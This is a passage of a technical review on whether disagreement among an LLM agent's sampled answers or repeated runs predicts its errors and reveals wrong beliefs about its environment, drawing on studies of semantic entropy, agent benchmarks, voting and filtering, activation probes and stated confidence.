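| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse on average in both harder settings, where questions had several right answers or were unclear. When several answers were right, the samples spread over them, so right answers looked like errors. When the question was unclear, the models almost never asked what it meant. They settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so disagreement was too low. An agent in a room with two doors could likewise answer "Is the door open?" ten times about the nearer door, and its consistent answers would not show that the question was unclear.

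One remedy is to predict whether a question is ambiguous and adjust for it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another to predict errors on clear ones. They weighted the two networks' predictions by the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous. With semantic entropy as the input and Qwen3-14B as the model, this raised PRR from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA, which has many ambiguous questions, and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

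The estimated probabilities worked better than the true labels, which gave only 0.47 and 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may also have picked up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. They did not predict ambiguity very accurately, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

Another approach is to vary the question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which a language model rewrites the question in several clearer versions and the model under test answers each version several times. The method splits the total entropy using the formula for several models, with versions of the question in place of models. It counts variation in the answers within versions as missing knowledge and variation between versions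 as ambiguity. For example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to teams or players. If every answer is the Yankees for the team version and Yogi Berra for the player version, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it counted as ambiguity. Walha and colleagues replace the groups of answers with graded similarities between answers. Their version detected ambiguous questions and predicted errors better than earlier methods.

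This method should work for the room with two doors, because "Is the left door open?" and "Is the right door open?" can have different answers. It doesn't help with the drawers, because "Where is the key?" is already clear. The method would count all 1.10 nats as missing knowledge, although the agent's belief is correct and more training wouldn't improve it.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for interactive agents, which can often reduce their uncertainty by asking another question. In the drawer example, the right amount of disagreement changes with each observation. It is 1.10 nats at the start, 0.69 after the agent finds one drawer empty, and zero once it finds the key. A fixed threshold that suits one step can therefore be wrong for the next.

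### When two rules mean the same thing

Semantic entropy also needs a way to decide which answers match, which is harder for an environment than for a fixed fact such as a country's capital. Lin and colleagues note that two differently worded database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls to a service can return different results if the environment has changed in between. Whether two steps on a website are equivalent depends on the agent's goal, and models trained to judge entailment between sentences don't have that information. Even the same sentence, such as "The door is open", means something different at step 3 than at step 9, so pooling samples from both steps would be a mistake.

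Rules are particularly hard to group by entailment. Suppose a door starts closed and several samples describe what its single lever does. "The lever toggles the door" and "An odd number of pulls leaves it open" predict the same outcome after any number of pulls. But neither sentence entails the other unless we add that the door started closed, so an entailment model may put them in separate groups. It is better to group rules by what they predict.

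| Rule | Samples | After 1 pull | After 2 pulls | After 3 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lever toggles the door | 3 | open | closed | open |
| An odd number of pulls leaves it open | 2 | open | closed | open |
| A pull opens the door, and it stays open | 4 | open | open | open |
| The door is open only after exactly one pull | 1 | open | closed | closed |

Grouping the samples by wording gives four groups and an entropy of 1.28 nats. Grouping them by predictions merges the top two rows of the table and lowers the entropy to 0.94 nats. All ten samples predict that one pull will open the door, so the entropy of that prediction is zero, but it is 0.67 nats for two pulls and 0.33 for three. A test of only the next pull would therefore show complete agreement among samples that assume quite different rules.

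Exact matches between predictions are always transitive, unlike an entailment model's judgments, so the order of the samples can't affect the groups. This is no longer guaranteed if a lever works only some of the time, because the program then needs a threshold for how close two predicted probabilities must be to count as a match.

The groups still depend on which situations the test covers. If the door starts open, one pull closes it under the toggle rule but leaves it open under the odd-number rule, so a test that includes this case puts the two rules in separate groups. A computer can derive the predictions if the samples express the rules as short programs. If a language model derives them from sentences instead, its mistakes can split rules that are equivalent or merge rules that aren't.

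### What would count as success

A good belief about the state matches what the history supports, even if the most likely answer turns out to be wrong. In a simulator, we can test this by averaging, over many rooms, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true state. In the 300 rooms with drawers, the even belief would average 1.10 and the lopsided one 1.61. If two agents face the same rooms with the same histories, the unavoidable part of this average is the same for both, so we can compare them without knowing the right distribution. The difference of 0.51 is therefore how much further the lopsided belief diverges from the right distribution.

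This test needs the true state because the agent's observations can hide an error. Suppose the key is equally likely to be in each of the three drawers, but an agent gives them probabilities of 1/3, 3/5 and 1/15 and opens only the first. It correctly expects to find the key there a third of the time, so no number of such observations would reveal that its belief is off by 0.34 nats. Murphy derives the general rule that partial observations can hide some or all of a mismatch but never make it look larger.

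A disagreement score works for beliefs about an environment's state if it ranks beliefs as less certain the further they diverge from what the agent's history supports. Ranking wrong answers below right ones isn't enough, because an agent with a perfect belief will often guess the wrong drawer. An evaluation should count failures from silent changes separately, because no score based on the history can detect those changes.

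A belief about an environment's rules should predict the results of actions the agent hasn't tried, from several starting states. A test of that belief has to include actions that would have different results under rival rules. In the lever example, the test needs at least two pulls. After seeing one pull open the door, an agent with no other evidence should be unsure what a second pull will do. If its samples all agree about the second pull, the agreement is unjustified even if the prediction comes true.

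When the rules change, a fair test starts from the first observation that the old and new rules predict differently. Suppose pulling a lever used to open a door, or leave it open if it already was, and someone rewires the lever to toggle the door. If the door is closed when the lever is rewired, the first pull opens it under either rule, so only the second pull can reveal the change. An increase in disagreement before then cannot be a response to the rewiring.

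## Does disagreement between repeated runs predict that an agent will fail?

Researchers usually test disagreement in agents by running one several times on each task and checking whether it fails more often on tasks where the runs disagree. This applies the idea behind self-consistency to whole trajectories instead of answers, but it doesn't measure beliefs directly.

### Comparing one run with another

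Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether methods designed for single answers also work for agents. They used five models and four sets of tasks. Three sets come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and another language model plays the customer. The fourth comes from BFCL-v4, which tests how well models call software tools. They ran each model on every task once with greedy decoding and three more times at temperature 0.7, then tested how well the methods' scores predicted whether the greedy run had succeeded.

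Runs can agree in some respects and differ in others. Suppose the greedy run in our room looks around, pulls a lever and walks to the door, while a sampled run pulls a lever, walks to the door and pulls a lever again. Bouchard and Chauhan have four ways to compare the actions:

- First-action agreement is 0, because one run starts by looking and the other by pulling.
- Action-set agreement is the number of action types that both runs use, divided by the number that either uses. Both runs pull and walk, but only one looks, so the result is 2/3, or 0.67.
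- Action-distribution agreement compares how often each type occurs. It is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and comes to 0.79.
- Edit agreement counts the changes that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one and subtracts the result from 1. Two changes in a sequence of three actions give 0.33.

Each score is then averaged over the three sampled runs. All four scores ignore the details of an action. If the agent has a single "pull" tool and specifies the lever separately, pulling the left lever counts as the same action as pulling the right one. Two runs that act on opposite beliefs about the levers can therefore be scored as agreeing perfectly.

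Final-message agreement, which uses an NLI model to estimate how likely the closing messages of two runs are to contradict each other, is closer to the original methods. But a closing message is only the agent's own report of what it did, and may not match its actions.

To measure judged-outcome agreement, a language model (Gemini Flash-Lite) reads two full transcripts and decides whether they reached the same result, even if the wording or order of steps differs. Its input doesn't include the task's hidden instructions or whether either run succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan checked its judgments against the airline's and shop's databases, using pairs in which at least one run had left the database in the state the task required. Of the pairs the model labeled equivalent, 88% were equivalent, and it identified 93% of the equivalent pairs.

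### How well agreement predicted success

The table compares agreement with token probabilities and with self-assessment, in which the model rereads the transcript and judges whether the run succeeded.

| Method | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Judged outcome | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Token probability | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
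| Final message | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |

Each average uses the variant that scored best for each model and task set, which favours methods with many variants. Action agreement has four variants and judged outcome has one. If four variants each have a true AUROC of 0.65 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is typical of these tests, the best of the four will average about 0.70. The errors here are probably correlated, so the real advantage is smaller, but it could still account for the gap between 0.705 and 0.686. Token probability scored poorly even with at least a dozen variants.

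The number of turns in a run, a much simpler score, predicted failure almost as well as judged-outcome agreement and needs no extra runs. On the three τ²-bench sets, judged-outcome agreement averaged 0.68 over the five models. Predicting failure for runs with more turns averaged 0.66, based on the separate results that Bouchard and Chauhan report. For the model MiniMax-M3 on the airline tasks, the number of turns scored 0.78, higher than any agreement score. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether agreement improves the prediction once the number of turns is known.

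More samples would probably help. Judged-outcome agreement averaged 0.63 with one sampled run and 0.68 with three, and several of the scores were still rising.

### When failed runs agree

Judged-outcome agreement had an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but only 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks, where failed runs tended to have higher agreement than successful ones. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 11% of the telecoms tasks, so the judge mostly compared failures with other failures.

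Figures for all of τ²-bench show how this can reverse the ranking. The judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of successful runs, 40% of pairs of failed runs and 22% of mixed pairs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs on every task. A successful greedy run will then match, on average,

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 29%

of the sampled runs, while a failed one will match

0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 38%.

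Failures therefore look more consistent than successes. With these match rates, successful runs agree with the samples more than failed runs do only if the success rate is above about 20%. The exact figure of 0.342 is uncertain, because only 12 of GPT-4o-mini's telecoms runs succeeded.

Judged-outcome agreement averaged 0.40 on tasks that the agent never solved in four runs, and the same on tasks it solved in only some runs, so low agreement doesn't show whether a task is worth retrying. The average was 0.96 on tasks the agent solved in all four runs, partly because these benchmarks usually define success by a required final state, which leaves successful runs little room to differ.

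Whole runs also build up different histories, so Bouchard and Chauhan held the history fixed to isolate the agent's next choice. They took GPT-4o-mini's 50 greedy runs on the airline tasks and, at each of the 647 points where the agent had to act, sampled the next action five times without carrying it out. The samples matched the original action 92% of the time, and this agreement predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.588.

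Of these tests, this experiment comes closest to sampling a belief from a fixed history. Bouchard and Chauhan suggest that whole runs give a stronger signal because they also reflect what happens later. But the best agreement score from whole runs was only 0.647 for this model and task set. Of the 50 runs, 12 succeeded, too few to tell the two results apart.

### Voting and filtering

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions at temperature 0.7. Each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant, and the agent could search them by title, read them and submit an answer. The ten runs on a question followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

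Mehta used disagreement to predict whether the most common answer was wrong. For each model, Mehta used the measure that worked best, which was the entropy of the answers for three models and the number of different action sequences for Gemini. The table also shows two ways to use three runs, voting and filtering. Filtering gives an answer only when all three runs agree.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy, filtered | Share answered when filtered |
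|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Filtering added 6 to 14 points for three of the models but only about 1 for Gemini. With ten runs, voting added 4.4 points for Llama and slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy.

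Filtering raises accuracy on the questions that are answered, but it leaves many unanswered, and most of the discarded answers were right. GPT-5's vote was correct on 80.1% of all questions, and questions with a unanimous vote account for 0.552 × 88.1 = 48.6 of those percentage points. The other 31.5 points come from the 44.8% of questions that filtering discards, so the vote was right on about 70% of them. Filtering makes sense if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, or if a person or a better model can answer the discarded questions.

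Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early mistakes. If an agent searches for the wrong person at the second step, everything it reads afterwards is about that person, and other runs that make the same mistake reach the same wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but comparing these gains with the much larger ones in Wang and colleagues' work is not a fair test of it, because Wang and colleagues used older and mostly less accurate models.

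Mehta also sorted the questions by whether the runs were consistent and whether the most common answer was right. Consistent runs had at most two different action sequences in ten runs, and inconsistent runs had at least four. Questions with exactly three are left out, so the first four columns don't add up to 100%. The last column is the share of all wrong majority answers that came from consistent runs. Mehta reports this share for Claude and Llama, and the other two values can be calculated from the accuracy of a ten-run vote.

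| Model | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong | Errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 5.5% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 25% |

Claude was the most accurate of the four models, but its errors were the hardest to detect from disagreement, and most of them were consistent. This resembles Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of errors in larger models, though these four models are too few to establish a trend.

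An agent can give the same answer in every run while taking different actions, which probably explains Gemini's results. When Gemini's three runs gave the same answer, it was wrong 26.6% of the time, or on about 17% of all questions. The equivalent figure for the other models is 7% or 8%. Yet Gemini was wrong with consistent actions on only 9% of questions, so it seems to have often reached the same wrong answer through different actions. Counting action sequences can catch these errors, which a filter based on answers misses.

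### Hard tasks and failing runs

Disagreement might predict failure only because hard tasks cause both. To check this, Mehta rated each question's difficulty by how often the four models answered it correctly. Across all questions, accuracy was 18 to 45 percentage points higher when a model's runs were consistent than when they weren't. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini, 11 for Llama, 7 for GPT-5 and about zero for Claude, which got nearly all of them right. Difficulty therefore explains much of the association but probably not all of it.

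On the 36 hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the four models, with consistent runs wrong more often than inconsistent ones. This was partly because of marking, as about 30% of the consistent "errors" on these questions were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With a more lenient measure of word overlap, consistent runs were 9 to 16 points more accurate for every model.

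A predictor can also have a high AUROC because it separates hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't tell which runs of a given task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easier task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the harder one 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because every run gets the same score.

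Mehta's scores have the same limitation, since each is assigned to a question rather than a run. Bouchard and Chauhan's scores compare one run with the others, so they could differ between runs of a task, but the main test scored only the greedy run. These results support using disagreement to decide which tasks to hand to a person or a stronger model, but they don't show that it can be used to detect when a particular run is going wrong.

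Predicting which runs of the same task will fail seems to be much harder than predicting which tasks a model tends to fail. On 80,036 programming runs by three Llama models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. A predictor given the run so far had an AUROC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty, where 0.5 is chance. A score based only on how often the model failed the task in its other runs reached 0.945 when all the runs were pooled. In a separate simulation, stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only if the within-task AUROC was at least roughly 0.84.

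*GraphACM* (2026) measures reliability per task. It scores how closely the actions in ten runs match and counts a task as solved if at least half the runs succeed. Across three models and three environments (household tasks described in text, everyday apps and a shopping site), its graph-based score had an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence and 0.729 for the best earlier consistency score. All the scores did worse on the shopping site, where failed runs often followed similar steps.

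Studies disagree about whether agreement between runs predicts failure better than stated confidence does. In Mehta's comparison on 100 questions, agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 and stated confidence only 0.48 to 0.55, and combining them did not help. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found the opposite over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Stated confidence at the final step averaged 0.85, and consistency scores were generally lower. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference in results. Stated confidence takes less compute, so it makes sense to test it first on the task in question.

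### Uncertainty at each step

Oh and colleagues argue that a useful score should cover the whole trajectory and be lower, on average, for runs that succeed. Using entropy, they split the total into three parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty in the initial request + uncertainty in each action + uncertainty in each observation,

where each action or observation is conditional on what came before. Sampling the next action from a fixed history measures only one action term. Repeating the whole run lets the observations vary as well, at least when the agent's own choices or the environment make them vary.

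A high total isn't always a bad sign. In the example of the key in one of three drawers, suppose the agent always opens them from top to bottom until it finds the key. There is no uncertainty in its actions once the observations are known, and it always succeeds. The first observation has an entropy of 0.64 nats. Two times in three, the agent has to open the second drawer, which has an entropy of 0.69. The total is

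0.64 + 2/3 × 0.69 = 1.10 nats,

the same as the uncertainty about the key at the start. An agent that gives up without looking has a total of zero and always fails. Oh and colleagues therefore want a method that credits an agent for gathering information, but most existing methods only add up or average the uncertainty of its actions.

In one study's tests on τ²-bench, token probability, token entropy and stated confidence, each averaged over a run, predicted failure with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.69. The researchers did not test agreement between runs, which they think takes too much computation for long tasks.

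Confidence in each step, even if perfectly calibrated, does not determine the probability that a run succeeds. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and reports 90% confidence in each. If the errors are independent, all ten steps will be right in 35% of runs. If one misunderstanding causes every error, so that the steps are either all right or all wrong, the figure is 90%. Lin and colleagues prove that this holds in general and find that errors at different steps of real runs are correlated. In their tests with runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also describe Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which estimates confidence from features of the whole run instead of combining step scores.

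Disagreement between runs in the early steps predicts failure only weakly. In Mehta's data, Llama's runs took different actions by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. But agreement at that step predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. *Last Step Matters* likewise concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long tasks.

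Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, try to estimate early in a run how much later steps will vary. Imagine two independent runs that start from the same history s. At each step t, a language model compares their actions and assigns a distance d of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if neither is clear. The divergence is the expected sum

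U(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, aₜ′)],

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9, two runs that take the same first action, unclear second actions and contradictory third actions contribute 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26.

A low value of U guarantees that most of the next actions share one meaning. If U is 0.1, at most 20% of pairs of next actions can differ in meaning, because each such pair adds at least 0.5 to the sum, so at least 80% of the next actions must share one meaning. However, the method compares actions at the same step number. If one run looks around first and then does exactly what the other did, every later pair is misaligned and may count as disagreement.

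A small network learns to predict U from the text of the history, so a new run can be scored without extra runs. Abichandani and colleagues used the prediction as a training reward rather than as a warning of failure. Training made the agents' progress steadier in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In the eighth, much of the trouble came from one task, where average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The reward had made the agent fail more consistently on that task, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

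*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) also tries to avoid the extra compute of repeated runs. It uses a model's hidden states at the fourth step to predict whether ten runs would be more or less consistent than the median. The best of five features had an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.88 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Like the semantic entropy probes, this method can't be expected to catch errors that a model repeats across runs.

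### Starting again from the same place

Repeated runs are comparable only if each one starts in the same environment, unchanged by earlier runs. Mehta's search tools met this condition because they read from a fixed collection of paragraphs. A booking agent, however, might change its environment. If its first run takes the last seat on a flight, the second will find the flight full, and the two runs will differ even if the agent would otherwise have made the same choices. Researchers can restore the seat between runs in a simulator, but they may not be able to do so with a real airline.

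Restoring the middle of a run is harder still. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looks for the mistake in a failed run by restarting the agent from saved points in it. The researchers could recreate only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because the others had printed values that changed each time. They also expected to learn something from failed runs on only 21 of 150 tasks, because the agent's success rate on the others was too high or too low. The agent solved 77 of the tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none.

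The sampling settings must also take full effect, or runs can agree even when the model is uncertain. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7, more than 99% of runs produced identical actions, because the service didn't fully apply the temperature unless another sampling setting was also changed.

Three HotpotQA runs cost between $0.03 and $0.15 per question, but the agents needed only four or five steps. On programming tasks, the four models Mehta tested averaged between 10 and 82 steps. The extra runs also account for nearly all the cost of Bouchard and Chauhan's method, since the judge adds only $0.002 per task.

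Even with enough money and a perfect reset, agreement between completed runs reveals little about which belief was wrong. Suppose an agent has no idea which of two levers opens a door. It tries the left one first in half its runs and the right one first in the other half, and switches if the door stays shut. Every run ends with the door open, so judged-outcome agreement is perfect despite the agent's initial uncertainty. Agreement would also be perfect for an agent that always pulls the wrong lever and then gives up.

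Finding the mistake afterwards is hard, even with the full transcript. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the two judge models that agreed most often, GPT-5.5 and o3, picked the same faulty step in 21 of 57 runs. Two human annotators agreed on 15 of 30 runs. Existing benchmarks offer little help, since only 4 of the 44 that Oh and colleagues surveyed assess every turn, and most record only how the run ended.

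## Does disagreement reveal a wrong belief about the current state?

A direct test would stop an agent partway through a task, ask it the same question about its environment many times from the same history, and check whether the answers vary more when they are wrong. No published study seems to do all of this. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a similar gap in calibration research, which has studied single questions rather than beliefs about a hidden state that must stay accurate over many steps. Two experiments come close to a direct test, and the rest of the evidence is indirect.

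### Two near misses

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) questioned language models while they played Mafia, a party game in which most players try to identify a secret minority. The program puts each question to a copy of a player's conversation, so neither the question nor the answer enters the game. At each of nine saved points, the researchers asked a player five times to rank the others by suspicion, then compared the top suspects in every pair of answers.

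The answers disagreed in 42 of 90 pairs. During introductions, when players have little information, 30 of 40 pairs (75%) disagreed. If a player chose at random among six others, its two answers would differ 83% of the time, so the observed rate is close to what we would expect from a player who knows nothing. At the three points taken from discussions and votes, all 30 pairs agreed.

Karpov and colleagues broke these results down by phase of the game but not by whether the suspect really was Mafia, so we don't know if the later agreement was justified. It may not have been, because in a separate set of games, only 61.4% of role guesses with a stated confidence of 80% or more were right, though their average confidence was 89.6%. The question is also a poor test of whether disagreement reveals a wrong belief. The published counts imply that two of the seven players were Mafia, so a player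 who had identified both could still split its answers between them.

The grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues also comes close to answering this question. They asked 528 questions about neighbouring cells in 33 states linked to the agent's failures, and sampled ten answers to each. They did not compare the spread of the answers with the truth, but their totals for the 132 questions about the key allow a rough check. Greedy decoding got 43 of these wrong, while the most common sampled answer was wrong on only 4. The two must therefore have differed in at least 39 of the 43 cases where the greedy answer was wrong, and in at most 4 of the 89 where it was right. Comparing the greedy answer with the sampled ones, as SelfCheckGPT does, would have caught about 90% of the greedy errors with few false alarms.

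That is encouraging for sampling, but the test was easy. The prompt contained the whole map, so the model didn't have to infer hidden state or rely on old observations that might be out of date. The most common sampled answer was wrong on only 8 of the 528 questions, which is too few to show whether disagreement predicts mistakes.

### Checks on an agent's notes

An agent's notes about its environment are beliefs too, and a SelfCheckGPT-style check could test them before they influence later steps. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) comes closest to doing this. It uses self-consistency to decide which notes an agent may store, based on whether the source text supports them. It contrasts this with judging notes by usefulness, which can't distinguish a fact from a false paraphrase that looks equally useful.

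*Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) checks notes against the conversation record instead of against other samples. The program finds the turn most relevant to each note and keeps the note if that turn entails it. Otherwise, it splits the note into single facts and checks each one, and a language model corrects or discards those that fail.

Both methods check whether a note follows from the record. Either might reject "The left lever opened the door" if the agent had only heard a click, but neither can detect that a note has since become false because of a change the agent didn't see.

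### Sampled, stated and decoded beliefs

The indirect evidence comes from three ways of measuring a belief. A sampled belief is the fraction of replies that give each answer when we ask the model the same question repeatedly. A stated belief is a probability, or a word such as "probable", that the model gives in a single reply. A decoded belief is the set of probabilities from a probe trained to predict the true state from the model's activations.

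An agent's sampled answers, its stated confidence, and a probe of its activations can indicate different levels of confidence at the same moment. For example, the agent might answer "open" in all ten samples and state 70% confidence, while a probe gives "open" a probability of 0.55. Self-consistency and semantic entropy use only the samples. A stated probability may be miscalibrated even when the samples are informative, and a probe may pick up information that never affects what the model says or does.

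### Decoded beliefs in a grid world

In the main part of their study, Okcu and colleagues decoded the beliefs of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, across 200 runs in a grid with 142 possible states. Each state combines the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. At each of 3,194 decisions, the researchers recorded the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again at the last three tokens of the reasoning. They used separate probes to predict the position, key status and door status from these activations. To get the decoded belief, they multiplied the three probabilities for each state and rescaled the results to add up to 1 across all valid states.

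They also estimated from the agent's choices how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action under the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the action the agent took. Suppose the belief assigns 70% probability to a square where moving right is best and 30% to one where moving left is best, and the best move is worth 1 and the other 0. If the agent moves left, its expected value is 0.3 instead of 0.7, so the gap is 0.4. If it knew the true square, it could always get 1, which is another 0.3, so its total expected loss is 0.7.

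| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.49 | 2.09 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's decoded beliefs were more spread out. If the entropies are in nats, they correspond to an even split over about four states before reasoning and eight after. A fixed entropy threshold would therefore flag more decisions after reasoning, even though the agent's actions then fitted the decoded beliefs better.

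On states that the probes had not seen in training, the accuracy of the door probe fell from 100% before reasoning to 88.6% after, and that of the position probe fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. These drops do not show that reasoning made the agent less sure where it was. The map stayed in the prompt throughout, and the last words of the reasoning may concern the chosen move more than the agent's position, so the state may be harder to read from those tokens. In a comparison on 15 states, the model answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, while the probes were right about 85% of the time before reasoning and 88% after.

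The estimated values also predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions in unseen states before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four possible actions. The researchers fitted the values separately for each condition, so part of the fall in the gap may come from a better fit or a different scale.

The answers a model gives during its reasoning are more informative about sampling. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at many points and asked the model about the state. In their larger runs, they used the model's scores for "yes", "no" and "unknown" to calculate the probability of each answer. With very many samples from the same point, each answer's share would approach that probability. Once the agent had settled on an action, its answers became more consistent but not noticeably more accurate. Across 45 decisions, average entropy fell from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, while accuracy went from 82.8%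 to 83.0%. These averages don't show whether the less certain answers were wrong more often at any given point.

### Agreement about what to do

Actions converged much more than answers about the state. The probability of the action the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. In the decisions with state reports, the preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of six answers about the current state changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. The agent switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

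In the clearest examples, the three wall collisions, the model correctly reported the wall and then moved into it. Ten samples about the wall could all be right and still give no warning of the bad move. Three selected cases can't show how common this is, but they show that an agent can fail without having a wrong belief that disagreement could detect.

Spread in actions and spread in beliefs are different measurements. An agent that knows exactly where it is may choose either of two equally short routes, so its actions vary while its beliefs don't. An uncertain agent can also act consistently if it acts whenever its belief passes a threshold. For example, an agent that walks to the door whenever it thinks the door is more likely open than shut will do so in all ten samples if it believes there is a 60% chance that the door is open. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' decisions followed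 such a threshold rule more closely than weaker models' decisions did, so agreement between their actions may hide considerable doubt.

The divergence score of Abichandani and colleagues measures only the spread in actions, so we can't use it to determine whether the agent thinks the door is open.

However, beliefs and actions are often closely linked, as Smolin and Wilder found for capable models. In one set of Mafia games, a player's last reported top suspect matched its vote 176 out of 204 times. Even in the grid world, adding answers about the state to a prediction based on behaviour somewhat improved forecasts of a switch to a worse move (the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.273 to 0.334). So asking about the state is worthwhile, but it's only a partial check on what the agent will do.

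### Confident claims about a hidden piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) measured a model's stated beliefs in a chess variant where a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was, which Joshi later checked against the game's log. The table covers captures of pieces that the model had given more than a 50% chance of being royal.

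| Model | Confident captures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a higher output limit | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 |

Captures are a biased sample, so the result of 1 in 62 is weaker evidence than it looks. A piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent is protecting. A correct capture also ends the game, so each game can contribute at most one correct capture but any number of wrong ones. The samples for the other models are small, and only the best and worst rates in the table clearly differ.

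Joshi also scored Flash-Lite's probabilities on every turn with a usable answer, which avoids this selection. From the point where royal status could have moved, these probabilities were less accurate than giving every opposing piece the same probability. None of the methods Joshi tried, including a program with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat equal probabilities against this opponent. The right belief was probably close to an even spread, as for the key in the drawers, and the model's confidence was unwarranted.

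The model gave only one set of probabilities per turn, so the study doesn't show whether repeated answers would have named different pieces, which would have exposed its false confidence, or the same wrong piece. A sampling method would also lose many of its samples in real games, where Flash-Lite gave usable answers on only 60.9% of turns, compared with 89.3% of isolated test positions.

### Agents that keep a list of beliefs

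Stated beliefs can still be useful to an agent. Li, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Imagination*, tested a planner called BeliefAct on a simulated household robot. The model writes questions, such as where a bottle is, and gives each possible answer a probability. While the robot was searching for an object, the object's actual room remained among the model's possible answers in 81% to 88% of rounds, compared with 38% to 50% for a method that kept probabilities over a map of the rooms.

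Removing the probabilities but keeping the ranked answers raised the average number of rounds on tasks with outside changes from 44.1 to 49.8. The probabilities therefore seem to help the planner, though Li and colleagues found that it was often overconfident about open-ended rules. In one task it gave a 95% probability to a mistaken theory of how to sort some food. As in the chess study, these are stated probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether repeated answers would have included the correct theory.

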